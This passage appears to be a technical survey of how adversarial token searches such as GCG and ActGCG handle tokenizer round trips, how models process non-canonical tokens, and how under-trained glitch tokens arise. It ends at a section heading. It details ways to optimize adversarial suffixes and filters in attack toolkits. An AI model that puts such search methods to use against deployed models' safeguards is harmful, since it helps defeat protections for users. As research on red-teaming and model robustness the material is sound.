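If the search ended at a distance of 2 from the target (a loss of 4) and re-tokenizing moves the activations by 6, the new distance is between 4 and 8, so the loss is between 16 and 64. The better the original match, the more the result depends on how far re-tokenizing moves the activations. If the search ended far from its target, the same movement makes less relative difference and could even bring the activations closer to the target.

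### Whether the meaning survives

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle ordinary questions in unusual tokens. It used three models fine-tuned to follow instructions and 20 benchmarks, which include general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics. Each model answered the same questions in three versions: in the canonical tokens, with those tokens randomly split further, and character by character. The table gives the share of its normal score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

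| Model | Random tokenization | Character by character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages combine very different results. With single-character tokens, Qwen lost nothing on DROP, a reading comprehension test, but fell from 72.4% to 45.8% on Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The share of the score a model keeps also understates the loss on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some points. OLMo kept 42% of its score on the harder ARC science questions, falling from 77.0% to 32.4%. Guessing among four answers would give about 25%, so OLMo lost most of its advantage over guessing.

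Scores generally fell further as the text was split more finely. Zheng and colleagues moved text away from its canonical tokenization, while a round trip moves it towards the canonical version and usually changes only a few tokens. Re-encoding a searched suffix should therefore do little harm to the meaning of any readable words in it, and may make them easier for the model to process. However, the experiment does not cover every kind of change, because its random tokenizations only split canonical tokens. A searched sequence can also have boundaries in the wrong place, as in "Th" + "ing", or tokens that are too long, as in "Th" + "inging".

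Sometimes the unusual tokens work better. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues kept the text the same but grouped the digits from the right, the way people write large numbers. This change alone raised Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Base models, which have not had instruction training, instead produced garbled text when given a question in single characters, with words such as "Yoou" and "haviin", although the answers were sometimes relevant. Zheng and colleagues propose that models recognize words split into unusual tokens but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues text in the style it finds, so it imitates the apparent misspellings. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like.

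When asked to repeat a word given in unusual tokens, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. The models were also given a misspelled word in canonical tokens and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Another test supports the part about instruction training. Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama base model on instructions and answers, then gave it prompts split into single characters. Common English words made up 78.6% of the words it wrote in response, but only 7.0% when they left out the chat template that separates instruction from answer. The model apparently needs a clear signal that its answer is a new turn and need not match the prompt's style. So a base model given a searched sequence could produce garbled output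 before the round trip and fluent output after it, even though the text is the same.

### How models rebuild split words

Models can recover the meaning because their early layers partly rebuild the words. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models questions split into single characters and compared the activations at each layer with every row of the embedding matrix. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At each model's best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the canonical tokens, Llama-3.2-3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5-7B just over half.

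To check whether the models use these recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed the matching directions from the activations. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in early layers, but hardly at all when they started in late layers. Blocking attention between the characters of the same word in the first five layers reduced recovery. However, the recovery score alone doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama but lost at most 9 percentage points on any of the four tests, while Llama lost more than 30 on each.

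*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) locates part of this process in the attention of layer 1. The experiment paired artificially split words that have the same ending, such as " po" + "or" and " err" + "or". Copying the output of layer 1's attention at the second token from one run into the other closed 50.8% of the gap between the two runs' activations at layer 30. The same operation on ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only 6.2%. A small change in how the model joins word fragments in an early layer can therefore have a large effect on activations many layers later.

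A model can rebuild a word without rebuilding the same activation vector, because later layers may need only the part of the vector that identifies the word. A loss based on squared distance counts every difference between the vectors, even those that later layers don't use.

### When the canonical tokens are worse

Jang and colleagues found that the canonical tokens can be the ones a model fails to handle. They built "improbable bigrams", pairs of partial UTF-8 tokens that complete each other's characters but are very unlikely to have appeared together in training. Most combine different writing systems, like サーミ能, which joins Japanese katakana to a Chinese character. To rule out under-trained tokens as the cause, they used only partial tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary.

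They asked each model to repeat or explain the phrase in four ways and counted a failure only if the model never reproduced it correctly. For comparison, they tested pairs of complete tokens with a similar amount of training. They also split the improbable phrases at character boundaries, so that サーミ能 became サー, ミ and 能, and encoded each part separately. The table shows the failure rates in the 2025 version of their study.

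| Model | Improbable pair | Pair of complete tokens | Improbable phrase, split by character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

Splitting the phrase removed 90% of the failures for Llama 3.1. Command R was the only model that did not improve, and Jang and colleagues could not establish why.

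This is compatible with the results of Zheng and colleagues, where models scored lower on most benchmarks without the canonical tokens, because the two studies used very different text. The canonical tokens of an ordinary question appeared together in similar combinations throughout training, so splitting them makes the model's task harder. An improbable bigram is also canonical, since Jang and colleagues checked that each one survives the round trip, but the model has probably never seen its two tokens side by side. Splitting it gives the model complete characters that it knows from other contexts, which helps even though the new sequence is longer and the tokenizer would never produce it.

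Surviving the round trip therefore shows only that some text can produce the token sequence, not that the model has learned to handle it. Searched suffixes often mix scripts and word fragments, so they probably resemble Jang and colleagues' phrases more than ordinary questions. Benchmark results are a poor guide to what a round trip will do to such text.

### How far the activation moves

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, come closest to measuring this directly. They took programming problems and re-split each canonical token with a probability of one half. At several layers of OLMo-2-7B, they subtracted the activation at the last token of the canonical prompt from the one for the altered prompt:

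$$x_\ell^{\mu}=h_\ell^{\mu}-h_\ell^{0}$$

Here *h* is the activation at layer ℓ, 0 stands for the canonical version, and μ stands for one of the alternatives. Jain and colleagues averaged this difference over many alternatives, which shows whether re-splitting moves the activation in a consistent direction. They also calculated the variance around the average, and repeated the measurement on checkpoints from different points in training.

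Both quantities shrank as training went on, but neither reached zero. The model thus learned to give similar activations to different tokenizations of the same text, without being trained to do so. At the final layer, however, the average difference grew. In this model, the last recorded layer differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, so rescaling may explain some of the growth. The middle layers matter more for ActGCG, whose targets came from layers 10 to 22 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

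These figures do not show how much of a search's progress a round trip would undo. They are absolute distances, which are hard to interpret without knowing the distance between the activations of two unrelated prompts. The prompts were also meaningful text. When Jain and colleagues introduced typing errors instead of re-tokenizing, the differences followed a similar pattern over training, which suggests that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances more generally.

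Dong and Qin measured how changing only the tokens affects updates in reinforcement learning, where a model's weights change according to how well its answers scored. Splitting one random token in each answer, about one token in 25, moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch of answers. For the plain gradient, before the optimizer turns it into an update, the ratio was 0.426. Models trained on the original tokens did better than those trained with a tenth of the tokens split in 14 of 18 paired runs, but the effect on training outcomes was uncertain because the confidence interval for the average difference in accuracy included zero. A change of tokens can evidently alter a model's internal calculations substantially without clearly affecting its performance.

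### The missing measurement

No published work seems to compare a searched sequence's activation loss before and after the round trip. An appendix to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) mentions that re-encoding optimized sequences had no noticeable effect on the success rate. However, that search re-encoded its candidates before scoring them, so it selected sequences that worked in their re-encoded form. The paper also measured success by the model's output, which can stay the same when the activations change.

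One reason to expect the loss to rise is that a full ActGCG run keeps the best of 128,000 candidates, and some of the winner's advantage probably depends on its exact tokens. But round-trip failures are local, so re-tokenizing usually leaves most of the suffix unchanged. It is unknown whether the loss would rise slightly or return to its value at the start of the run.

An experiment to answer it would be fairly cheap. Researchers could run ActGCG without a round-trip filter, put each finished suffix through the round trip as part of the complete prompt, and compute the loss again at the same filler tokens. A useful measure is the share of the search's progress that is lost:

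$$F=\frac{\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}(s)}{\mathcal{L}(s_0)-\mathcal{L}(s)}$$

where *s*₀ is the row of x's that the search started from. If the loss fell from 100 to 20 during the search and rose to 60 after the round trip, *F* would be 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that the round trip had undone all the progress, and a negative value that it had improved the match. Suffixes that survive always have an *F* of 0, so the average should include only those that changed. Akar's 30 prompts might yield too few of these.

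The experiment would also need to compare re-tokenizing with changes that alter the text. ActGCG already computes the exact loss for hundreds of single-token swaps at every step. If re-tokenizing raised the loss as much as a typical swap at the same place, keeping the spelling would have done little to preserve the activation match. A much smaller rise would suggest that the model was rebuilding the same words from different tokens. Counting the German answers before and after re-tokenizing would then show whether the behaviour persists even if the activation no longer matches.

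### Whether a token-only result counts

A non-canonical sequence exists only as token numbers, so one can run the model on it but no user can type it. The argument for accepting such token-only results is that the network computes activations from token numbers, and the tokenizer is a separate program. If the question is which inputs bring the network into a given state, excluding sequences because of the tokenizer's merge rules leaves out part of the answer. For example, the theorem of Mishra and colleagues covers all token sequences, so a token-only sequence is good evidence of how close an input can get to a steered activation. The same reasoning applies to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used a modified GCG to find answers with extreme scores, and those scores are facts about the reward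 model even if no one could type the answers.

Non-canonical sequences also occur in ordinary generation. When a model samples "T" followed by "he", both tokens stay in its context, without being decoded and re-encoded, while it generates the rest of the answer. Some reinforcement-learning systems keep the sampled token numbers for training, so these sequences can become training data. Such sequences are rare, though. In Dong and Qin's samples, re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of tokens in any setting.

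The opposing case is based on how models are trained. Vieira and colleagues point out that non-canonical sequences never occur in a corpus of encoded text, however large, and they regard the probability that models give to such sequences as a mistake. They are concerned with predicting text, but the argument also applies to searches. Ordinary training never directly tests the network on these inputs, so its response to them may be an accidental result of what it learned elsewhere. Non-canonical sequences also vastly outnumber canonical ones at longer lengths, so an unrestricted search has many opportunities to find such accidents. And if the aim is to learn what kind of text puts the model in a certain state, a sequence that the tokenizer can't produce from any text doesn't show this.

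The argument from training is weaker than the argument about text, because a canonical string of twenty unrelated fragments was almost certainly absent from the training data too. Improbable bigrams show that models can fail on canonical sequences that are merely unfamiliar. A token-only sequence can support a claim about what the network computes, but a claim about prompts requires measuring the loss after the round trip. Researchers who report a token-only sequence also need to publish its token IDs, because anyone who copies the printed text into the model will run a different input.

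## Checking the round trip during the search

If the result of a search has to work as typed text, the search needs a round-trip test. Researchers can run the test once on the finished sequence or on every candidate. They can also re-encode each candidate and score the resulting tokens.

### Testing only the finished sequence

A single test at the end requires one decoding and one encoding per run, and it doesn't restrict which gradient-based swaps the search can use. If the final sequence fails, the researcher can accept the re-encoded tokens, whatever their loss, or run the search again. With the invented probability of 0.95 for each join, 38% of twenty-token sequences pass, so getting one that passes would take between two and three runs on average. With a probability of 0.8, it would take about 69.

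Saving the sequence from every step and returning the lowest-loss one that passes the round-trip check takes less compute than restarting the search, but it may not help much. Consecutive sequences differ by one token, so adjacent tokens that re-encode differently can remain for many steps. The last sequence that passes may come from early in the run, when the loss was still high.

Results can also be misleading if the round trip hasn't been checked. Gray Swan AI's nanoGCG returns its best result as a string, along with the loss. If its filter is off, that loss was computed on the tokens from the search, and the string may encode to different tokens.

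### Filtering every candidate

The option for nanoGCG's default filter is called `filter_ids`. With it, a step looks roughly like this:

```
candidates = sample_swaps(current, shortlist)   # e.g. 512, one token changed in each
valid = []
for c in candidates:
    if encode(decode(c)) == c:
        valid.append(c)
if valid is empty:
    stop, sample again, or keep all candidates
run the model on every sequence in valid
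current = the sequence in valid with the lowest loss
```

Programs differ in what they do when no candidate survives. The filter in PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg*, another GCG implementation, stops with an error message that suggests turning the filter off or choosing a different starting string. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more lenient rule that discards failing candidates unless all of them fail. This lets the search continue, but it may end on a non-canonical sequence, so the result needs another test.

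With the strict filter, if the starting sequence survives the round trip, every later one does too, because the search only moves to candidates that passed. A run with 512 candidates at each of 250 steps makes 128,000 round trips of about twenty tokens each, which take little compute compared with running the model. The filter comes before the forward passes, so the model never runs on candidates that fail.

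### Restricting the problem to canonical sequences

Researchers can also include the round trip in the problem definition. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo et al., 2026) does this in a study of model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. In the paper's example, an edit changes the model's answer about an athlete's position from quarterback to midfielder. The researchers wanted to know whether a prefix before the question could bring back the original answer without changing the weights again.

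Their method, called MEMENTO, has two versions. One optimizes a soft prompt of 16 vectors. The other searches for 16 tokens within the set

$$\mathcal{A}=\{a\in\mathcal{V}^{16}:\mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(a))=a\}$$

where 𝒱 is the vocabulary and *a* is the prefix. The search is GCG with a round-trip filter, much like nanoGCG's, but Baser and colleagues took two precautions. They started from a row of different words, each with a space before it, that satisfies the condition. They also sampled four times as many candidates as they needed at each step, 1,024 instead of 256, so that 256 would remain after filtering. Scoring those 256 takes about 4,096 forward passes, because the search tests each one on eight facts and computes the probability of both the original and the edited answer.

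Baser and colleagues trained the prefixes on 1,000 facts and tested them on 1,000 others. They counted a fact as recovered if the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's. The table shows averages over five editing techniques. The times are for one of them, MEMIT, on a single GPU.

| Model | Recovered with soft prompt | Recovered with text prompt | Time for soft prompt | Time for text prompt |
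|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.6% | 52.4% | 0.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| GPT-J | 79.2% | 48.4% | 0.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.4% | 46.2% | 1.6 hours | 6.3 hours |

Overall, the soft prompts recovered 80.1% of the facts and the text prompts 49.0%. The round-trip condition accounts for only part of this gap, because the text version also leaves out two of the four terms in the soft prompt's loss and can only use rows of the embedding matrix, whereas a soft prompt can use any vector.

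The missing loss terms probably explain little of the gap. For MEMIT, Baser and colleagues also trained soft prompts with only the main loss term. These still recovered 74.5% to 82.0% of the facts, depending on the model, compared with 46% to 50% for the text prompts. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the restriction to real tokens and the difficulty of searching among them. The filter may also contribute, but Baser and colleagues report no run without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

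### Scoring the re-encoded text

When a candidate fails the round trip, a search can replace it with the re-encoded tokens instead of discarding it, and compute the loss on those tokens, as the search in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* did. The search then computes every loss on a sequence that the tokenizer produces from some text.

However, the round trip can change the number of tokens. In a GPT-2 example from Vieira and colleagues, "tha" + "n" + "ks" comes back as the single token "thanks". A program that runs candidates through the model in batches then has to pad them to the same length, and the next search step may have more or fewer positions to change.

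In Dong and Qin's samples, the round trip reduced the number of tokens far more often than it increased it. If searched sequences behave similarly, a suffix could shrink over hundreds of steps unless the program sets a minimum length or adds new tokens.

Re-encoding also makes the gradient less reliable for choosing which candidates to test. Suppose the gradient ranks "he" highly as the token to put after "t". Re-encoding merges the two into "the", so the search scores a sequence containing a token whose embedding played no part in the estimate. The exact test still gives the correct loss for that sequence. Several candidates may also re-encode to the same sequence, and the search wastes forward passes on these duplicates unless it removes them.

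A compromise is to accept re-encoded candidates only if the number of tokens has not changed. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a watermarking method that hides one bit in each token, so an extra or missing token would shift all the later bits. After generating each token, the method checks that the text so far re-encodes to the same number of tokens. "Th" + "ing" would pass this test because it re-encodes as "T" + "hing". A token search can accept this change as long as the program scores "T" + "hing" and continues from there.

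### Testing two pairs instead of the whole sequence

The pair theorem, by which a BPE sequence is canonical exactly when all its adjacent pairs are, leads to a cheaper test. Suppose the current sequence *s* is canonical and a candidate replaces the token at position *i* with *w*. Only the two pairs that include *w* are new, so the candidate is canonical if and only if both of them are:

$$(s_{i-1},\,w)\quad\text{and}\quad(w,\,s_{i+1})$$

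This follows directly from the theorem, although no one seems to have published it as a method for token search.

In work on text generation, Vieira and colleagues also give a way to test a pair of tokens without re-encoding it. The tokenizer built each token by a known series of merges. A merge across the boundary must join a piece at the right edge of the first token to a piece at the left edge of the second. This merge breaks the pair if its rule comes before the rule that joins the left piece to the rest of its own token, and no later than the corresponding rule for the right piece. A tie with the right piece's rule still breaks the pair because the encoder applies a rule at the leftmost place first. A piece that is a whole token has no competing rule.

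In the earlier example, "Th" + "ing", the rule that joins "T" to the "h" at the right edge of the first token makes token 817. The rule that joins "h" to "ing" makes token 722, so it comes earlier. "ing" is the whole second token and has no competing rule. The pair is therefore non-canonical, and the program can establish this without encoding "Thing".

Vieira and colleagues found it impractical to test all pairs in advance and store the results for large vocabularies. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has over 16 billion ordered pairs. A search needs only the pairs that involve its current tokens, and the test can compare one token with the entire vocabulary in a single operation. The search could rule out unsuitable tokens at each position before it makes the shortlist, so every candidate it sampled would be canonical, apart from the exceptions below. After a swap at position *i*, only the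 two adjacent positions have a new neighbour, so the program would need to update the results only for those two.

This is probably a bigger advantage than the time saved on tokenization, which is small. Lower-ranked tokens would replace the excluded ones in the shortlist. Cardoso and colleagues found helpful swaps spread almost evenly over the ranks, so this may do little harm, although the search would miss any excluded token near the top that would have brought a very large improvement.

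### Where the two-pair check fails

The theorem does not cover pre-tokenization, which can make the validity of a pair depend on text further away. Suppose a GPT-2 suffix contains two single line-break tokens followed by "I", which is a canonical sequence, and the search replaces "I" with " I", which starts with a space. Both pairs that include the new token are canonical, so the candidate passes the two-pair check. But the space is now the last whitespace character before the word, so the pre-tokenization pattern puts the two line breaks in the same chunk and the encoder merges them. The pair of line-break tokens is no longer canonical, even though the swap changed neither of them.

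A search can catch such cases by running the two-pair check on all candidates, then a full round trip on the passing candidate with the lowest loss. If that candidate fails, the search tries the next best. This usually adds one round trip per step. The full round trip does not recover candidates that the pair check wrongly rejected, such as one that puts a second single line break before "I".

### Fewer candidates per step

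If each new join is canonical with probability *q*, independently of the others, a candidate with one changed token passes the round-trip check with probability *q*², because the change creates two new joins and the rest are already canonical. With *q* = 0.8 this is 64%. A completely random sequence would pass far less often. The table shows the results for a search that samples 512 candidates per step.

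| Probability per join | Candidates that survive | Survivors out of 512 | Sample needed to keep 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 462 | 567 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 328 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 128 | 2,048 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 46 | 5,689 |

The fourfold sampling in MEMENTO is therefore enough, on average, for any *q* of at least 0.5. nanoGCG can also change several tokens in each candidate, which affects more joins. Changing two non-adjacent tokens affects four joins, so with *q* = 0.8 only 41% of candidates would pass the round-trip check.

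Losing candidates matters more when good swaps are rare. Suppose that one candidate in 100 lowers the loss, among canonical and non-canonical candidates alike. A batch of 512 then has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one improvement, and a batch of 328 has a 96.3% chance. Improvements are harder to find late in a search. If only one candidate in 1,000 lowers the loss, the chances fall to 40% and 28%. Standard GCG moves to the best candidate even if it is worse than the current sequence, so a step without an improvement can raise the loss. A filter that does not replace the candidates it discards therefore probably does the most harm near the end of a run.

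The filter probably also favours whole words over fragments. With a tokenizer like GPT-2's, a word that starts with a space cannot merge with the text before it, whereas a fragment without a space often can. This preference may make the result easier to read, but it may also exclude the fragments that would have matched the target best.

No published study seems to run the same activation search with and without the filter. A fair comparison would give both versions the same number of forward passes. It would also measure the loss after the round trip, because the unfiltered search may report a loss for tokens that no text produces.

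### Dead ends and the starting sequence

If each candidate had an independent 64% chance of passing the round-trip check, a batch of 512 would almost never fail completely. When a whole batch does fail, the cause is probably in the part of the sequence that the swaps leave unchanged.

Suppose the current sequence has twenty tokens and one bad pair in the middle. Only a swap at one of that pair's two tokens can repair it, and those are a tenth of the positions. With *q* = 0.8, about 6% of candidates pass, or 33 out of 512. If two bad pairs share no token, no single swap can repair both, so every candidate fails. A program could still make progress by moving to a candidate with fewer bad pairs. Each swap repairs at most two pairs, so if all nineteen were bad, repairing them would take at least ten swaps.

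A program that encodes a string to get its starting tokens should not have this problem, since the encoder's output is normally canonical. Yet a comment in PandaGuard's code warns that all candidates can fail, for example with the Llama 3 tokenizer and a bad starting string, possibly because the software library cleans up decoded text. If the starting string is a row of exclamation marks with spaces between them, a decoder that deletes spaces before punctuation returns "!!!!", which encodes to different tokens. Changing one token leaves most of these marks in place, so the candidates also fail. Turning off the clean-up or starting from a row of x's, nanoGCG's default, solves this.

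The row of words in MEMENTO is a particularly safe starting point. Replacing a word with another that begins with a space leaves both joins intact. A fragment with no leading space can break only the join on its left, because the word on its right still begins with a space.

A real text is also a valid starting point, since its encoding is canonical. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) starts a gradient-guided search from real text, but does so to keep the results close to fluent language. That search also keeps several sequences at each step and adds 15 random candidates to avoid settling on a solution too early. In a filtered search, keeping several sequences would also let the search continue from the others if one had few valid swaps.

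Even from a valid start, a filtered search that changes one token at a time cannot reach every canonical sequence. For example, the two partial UTF-8 tokens in the string サーミ能 pass the round trip only together. The search would have to insert one of them first, next to complete characters, and that candidate would fail. Changing both tokens at once would work, but the search would have to pick the right two by chance. Excluding such pairs may do little harm, since Jang and colleagues found that models often fail to handle them.

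### Including the surrounding text

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports that filters that test the searched tokens separately from the rest of the prompt let through some sequences that no text can produce. Suppose a program puts a space between the question and the suffix, and encodes "Where is the station? " and "x x x" separately. The model receives a token for the space and then "x". When a user types the whole prompt, many tokenizers instead produce the single token " x". The suffix passes the filter because it never encodes the space and the first "x" together.

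Testing the complete prompt for each candidate avoids this, but with a 500-token prompt and 512 candidates, the tokenizer has to encode about 256,000 tokens per step instead of about 10,000. The two-pair check avoids most of this work. It can treat the last token of the question and the first token after the suffix as fixed neighbours, so the first and last positions of the suffix have two joins like every other position. The program then needs to encode the complete prompt only for the best candidate at each step.

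A prefix that has to work with many questions is harder to check. Baser and colleagues' condition applies only to the prefix itself, so the prefix's last token could still merge with the start of some questions. Starting every question with a space would prevent most of these merges in tokenizers like GPT-2's.

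## How under-trained tokens enter a vocabulary and how they are detected

A sequence that is unchanged by the round trip can still contain under-trained tokens, such as GPT-2's " TheNitrome", which is part of a Reddit username. Such tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer on one body of text and then train the model on another. A pair of pieces that is frequent in the first becomes a token even if it rarely occurs in the second.

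### Tokenizers and models trained on different text

The best-known under-trained token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is also a Reddit username. GPT-2's tokens are numbered in the order BPE created them, and *A new class of glitch tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this order to look for the origins of such tokens. The shorter token "GoldMagikarp" (42202) is close to " TheNitromeFan" (42090) and to multi-digit numbers such as "412" (42215). A likely source is a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, each posting the next number under a username.

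Several later models reused GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each of the models below and counted those the model almost never produced when prompted to repeat them.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | 49 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 |
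| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX trained both the tokenizer and the model on the Pile, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo uses nearly the same vocabulary but different training text, and 178 failed. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed case in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, whose training text presumably contained the name more often. The models also differ in size and design, so this is not a controlled comparison, but in both families the counts are higher for models trained on different text from the tokenizer.

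Developers may also process text from the same source differently for the tokenizer and for the model. In GPT-2, the tokens for the tab and the carriage return (a character that some systems put at the end of a line) appear untrained, although both are common in computer files. Many of Mistral's under-trained tokens are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return. Yi 9B has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", which may come from line breaks written as "\n" that lost their backslash when the developers prepared the tokenizer's text.

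Developers who extend an existing vocabulary inherit its problems and can add new ones. Alibaba built the tokenizer for its Qwen models by extending an OpenAI tokenizer from about 100,000 tokens to over 150,000. The additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text. Other entries are untrained by design, since developers often reserve blank tokens for later use.

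### Tokens from a single document

BPE training counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it, so a single repetitive file can create tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens to their sources in the public tokenizer data for StarCoder2, an open family of code models. Several long tokens are pieces of a run-together string of Latin filler text, which one document repeats to illustrate the maximum length of a Java variable name. Tokens such as "BjKPZFq" come from a document containing encoded binary data. "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a Swiss German dialect, comes from the source code of a word game that sorts its solutions by dialect.

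*From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts account for 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens, and that adding punctuation and uppercase Latin tokens brings the share to 64.8%. The study attributes this to tokenizers that fit too closely to a few large code repositories. CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder have larger vocabularies with more room for natural languages, and most of their under-trained tokens are non-Latin words or characters.

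The last merges are especially likely to produce under-trained tokens, because BPE has already merged the frequent pairs. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers that were trained on the same corpus and shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one continued with ordinary BPE and the other switched to joining whole words into multi-word tokens. A small language model trained with the second tokenizer had far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of unused entries than one trained with the first. The study did not test how the models behaved on these tokens, but the comparison suggests that ordinary BPE fills part of its vocabulary with tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data.

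### Fragments left over from merging

BPE keeps the shorter tokens that it merges into longer ones, and some of them rarely occur outside the longer ones. For example, " TheNitrome" is number 42089 in GPT-2's vocabulary and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090. When the full name appears in a text, the encoder forms " TheNitrome" and then merges it into the longer token, so the model receives only 42090. It receives 42089 only when something other than "Fan" follows " TheNitrome", and almost no text contains that. Many partial UTF-8 tokens are left over from byte merges in the same way.

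Fragments of ordinary words can be just as rare. " practition" (17629) is a building block of " practitioners" (24068) and " practitioner" (32110). *A new class of glitch tokens* reports only 13 examples of the token by itself in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Most were misspellings or words broken by line breaks. In " practitionerr", for example, the encoder joins "er" and "r" into "err" (8056) before it reaches the rule that would have built " practitioner", so " practition" remains a separate token.

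The post suggests that a small gap between the token numbers of a fragment and its longer version is a warning sign, since it means the fragment was barely more frequent than the whole. This check requires neither the model nor its training data, but it misses cases like " practition", where the gap is over 6,000, and it can flag fragments that have other uses. Counting occurrences directly is more reliable. *Glitch token catalog*, another LessWrong post, counted how many of 20,610 OpenWebText files contain each GPT-2 token. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with those already known to cause strange behaviour, and most of the rare tokens tested in that post also caused it.

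### What happens to an unused input embedding

Besides the embedding matrix, a language model has an output matrix with one row per token. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with each output row and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Some models use the same matrix for both purposes, which is called tying the embeddings. In untied models, each token has separate input and output rows, and training updates them very differently.

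If a token does not appear in the input at a given step, the gradient for its input row is exactly zero. Without any other influence, the row of a token that never appears would keep its random initial value throughout training. Many training recipes, however, include weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the length of an unused row after *T* steps as

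$$\lVert e^{(T)}\rVert=\lVert e^{(0)}\rVert\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)$$

where η is the learning rate at step *t* and λ is the strength of the decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies the row by 0.99996. After 100,000 steps, about 2% of the original length remains, and after 500,000 steps about two billionths.

Liu and colleagues checked the formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training data. It has 251 input rows shorter than one millionth, and none of those tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. This is weak evidence that they never occurred in training, because the sample is less than a ten-thousandth of the 5.13 trillion training tokens. A token could occur 10,000 times in the full text and still have an even chance of being absent from the sample. The row lengths are stronger evidence,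 because all but one of the 251 lie between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², which agrees with the formula for a row that never received a gradient. The exception is about 200,000 times longer, perhaps because that token did occur in training.

Weight decay does not shrink unused input embedding rows toward zero in every model. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, it affects only the weights used in a given step, so unused rows merely stay short. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, version 1.7 applied it to the embeddings, and OLMo 2 exempts them. The length of an input row is therefore good evidence of under-training only if one knows how the developers trained the model.

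### How output embeddings and tied embeddings differ

Every output row takes part in every prediction, including the rows of tokens that never occur. With the usual training loss, the gradient for the output row *o* of token *w* is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial o_w}=(p_w-y_w)\,h$$

where *h* is the model's final vector, *p* is the probability it gave to the token, and *y* is 1 if the token was the correct answer and 0 if not. For a token that is never correct, *y* is always 0. Each training step then moves its row a little in the direction of −*h*, which lowers its score the next time a similar vector comes up.

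The final vector is the same for all tokens at a given prediction, so the rows of tokens that are never correct all move in the same direction, by amounts that depend on the tokens' probabilities. If the final vectors have a common component, as they usually do, these small movements add up. Land and Bartolo describe untrained tokens as moving away from the model's mean output vector, and expected them to end up pointing in a similar direction. The steps shrink as the probabilities fall, but the rows keep a substantial length. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens whose input rows had decayed to almost nothing and found that 92% still had output rows at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median.

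In a model with tied embeddings, each token has a single row that receives gradient from both the input and output sides. An unused token gets none from the input side, but the output side keeps pushing its row in the common direction, which keeps it from shrinking toward zero. Liu and colleagues checked 291 published models for reachable tokens with rows shorter than one millionth. They found none in the 101 tied models, but 67 of the 190 untied models (35.3%) had at least one. Tied models can have just as many under-trained tokens, but the rows of those tokens have ordinary lengths.

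This matters for token search because the network receives very different inputs in tied and untied models. In an untied model trained with weight decay, an under-trained token may enter as a near-zero vector, and first-layer attention then fills that position with information from the preceding tokens. In a tied model such as Google's Gemma-2-2B, which Akar used, the token enters as a vector of normal size that training shaped only to stop the model from predicting that token.

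### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

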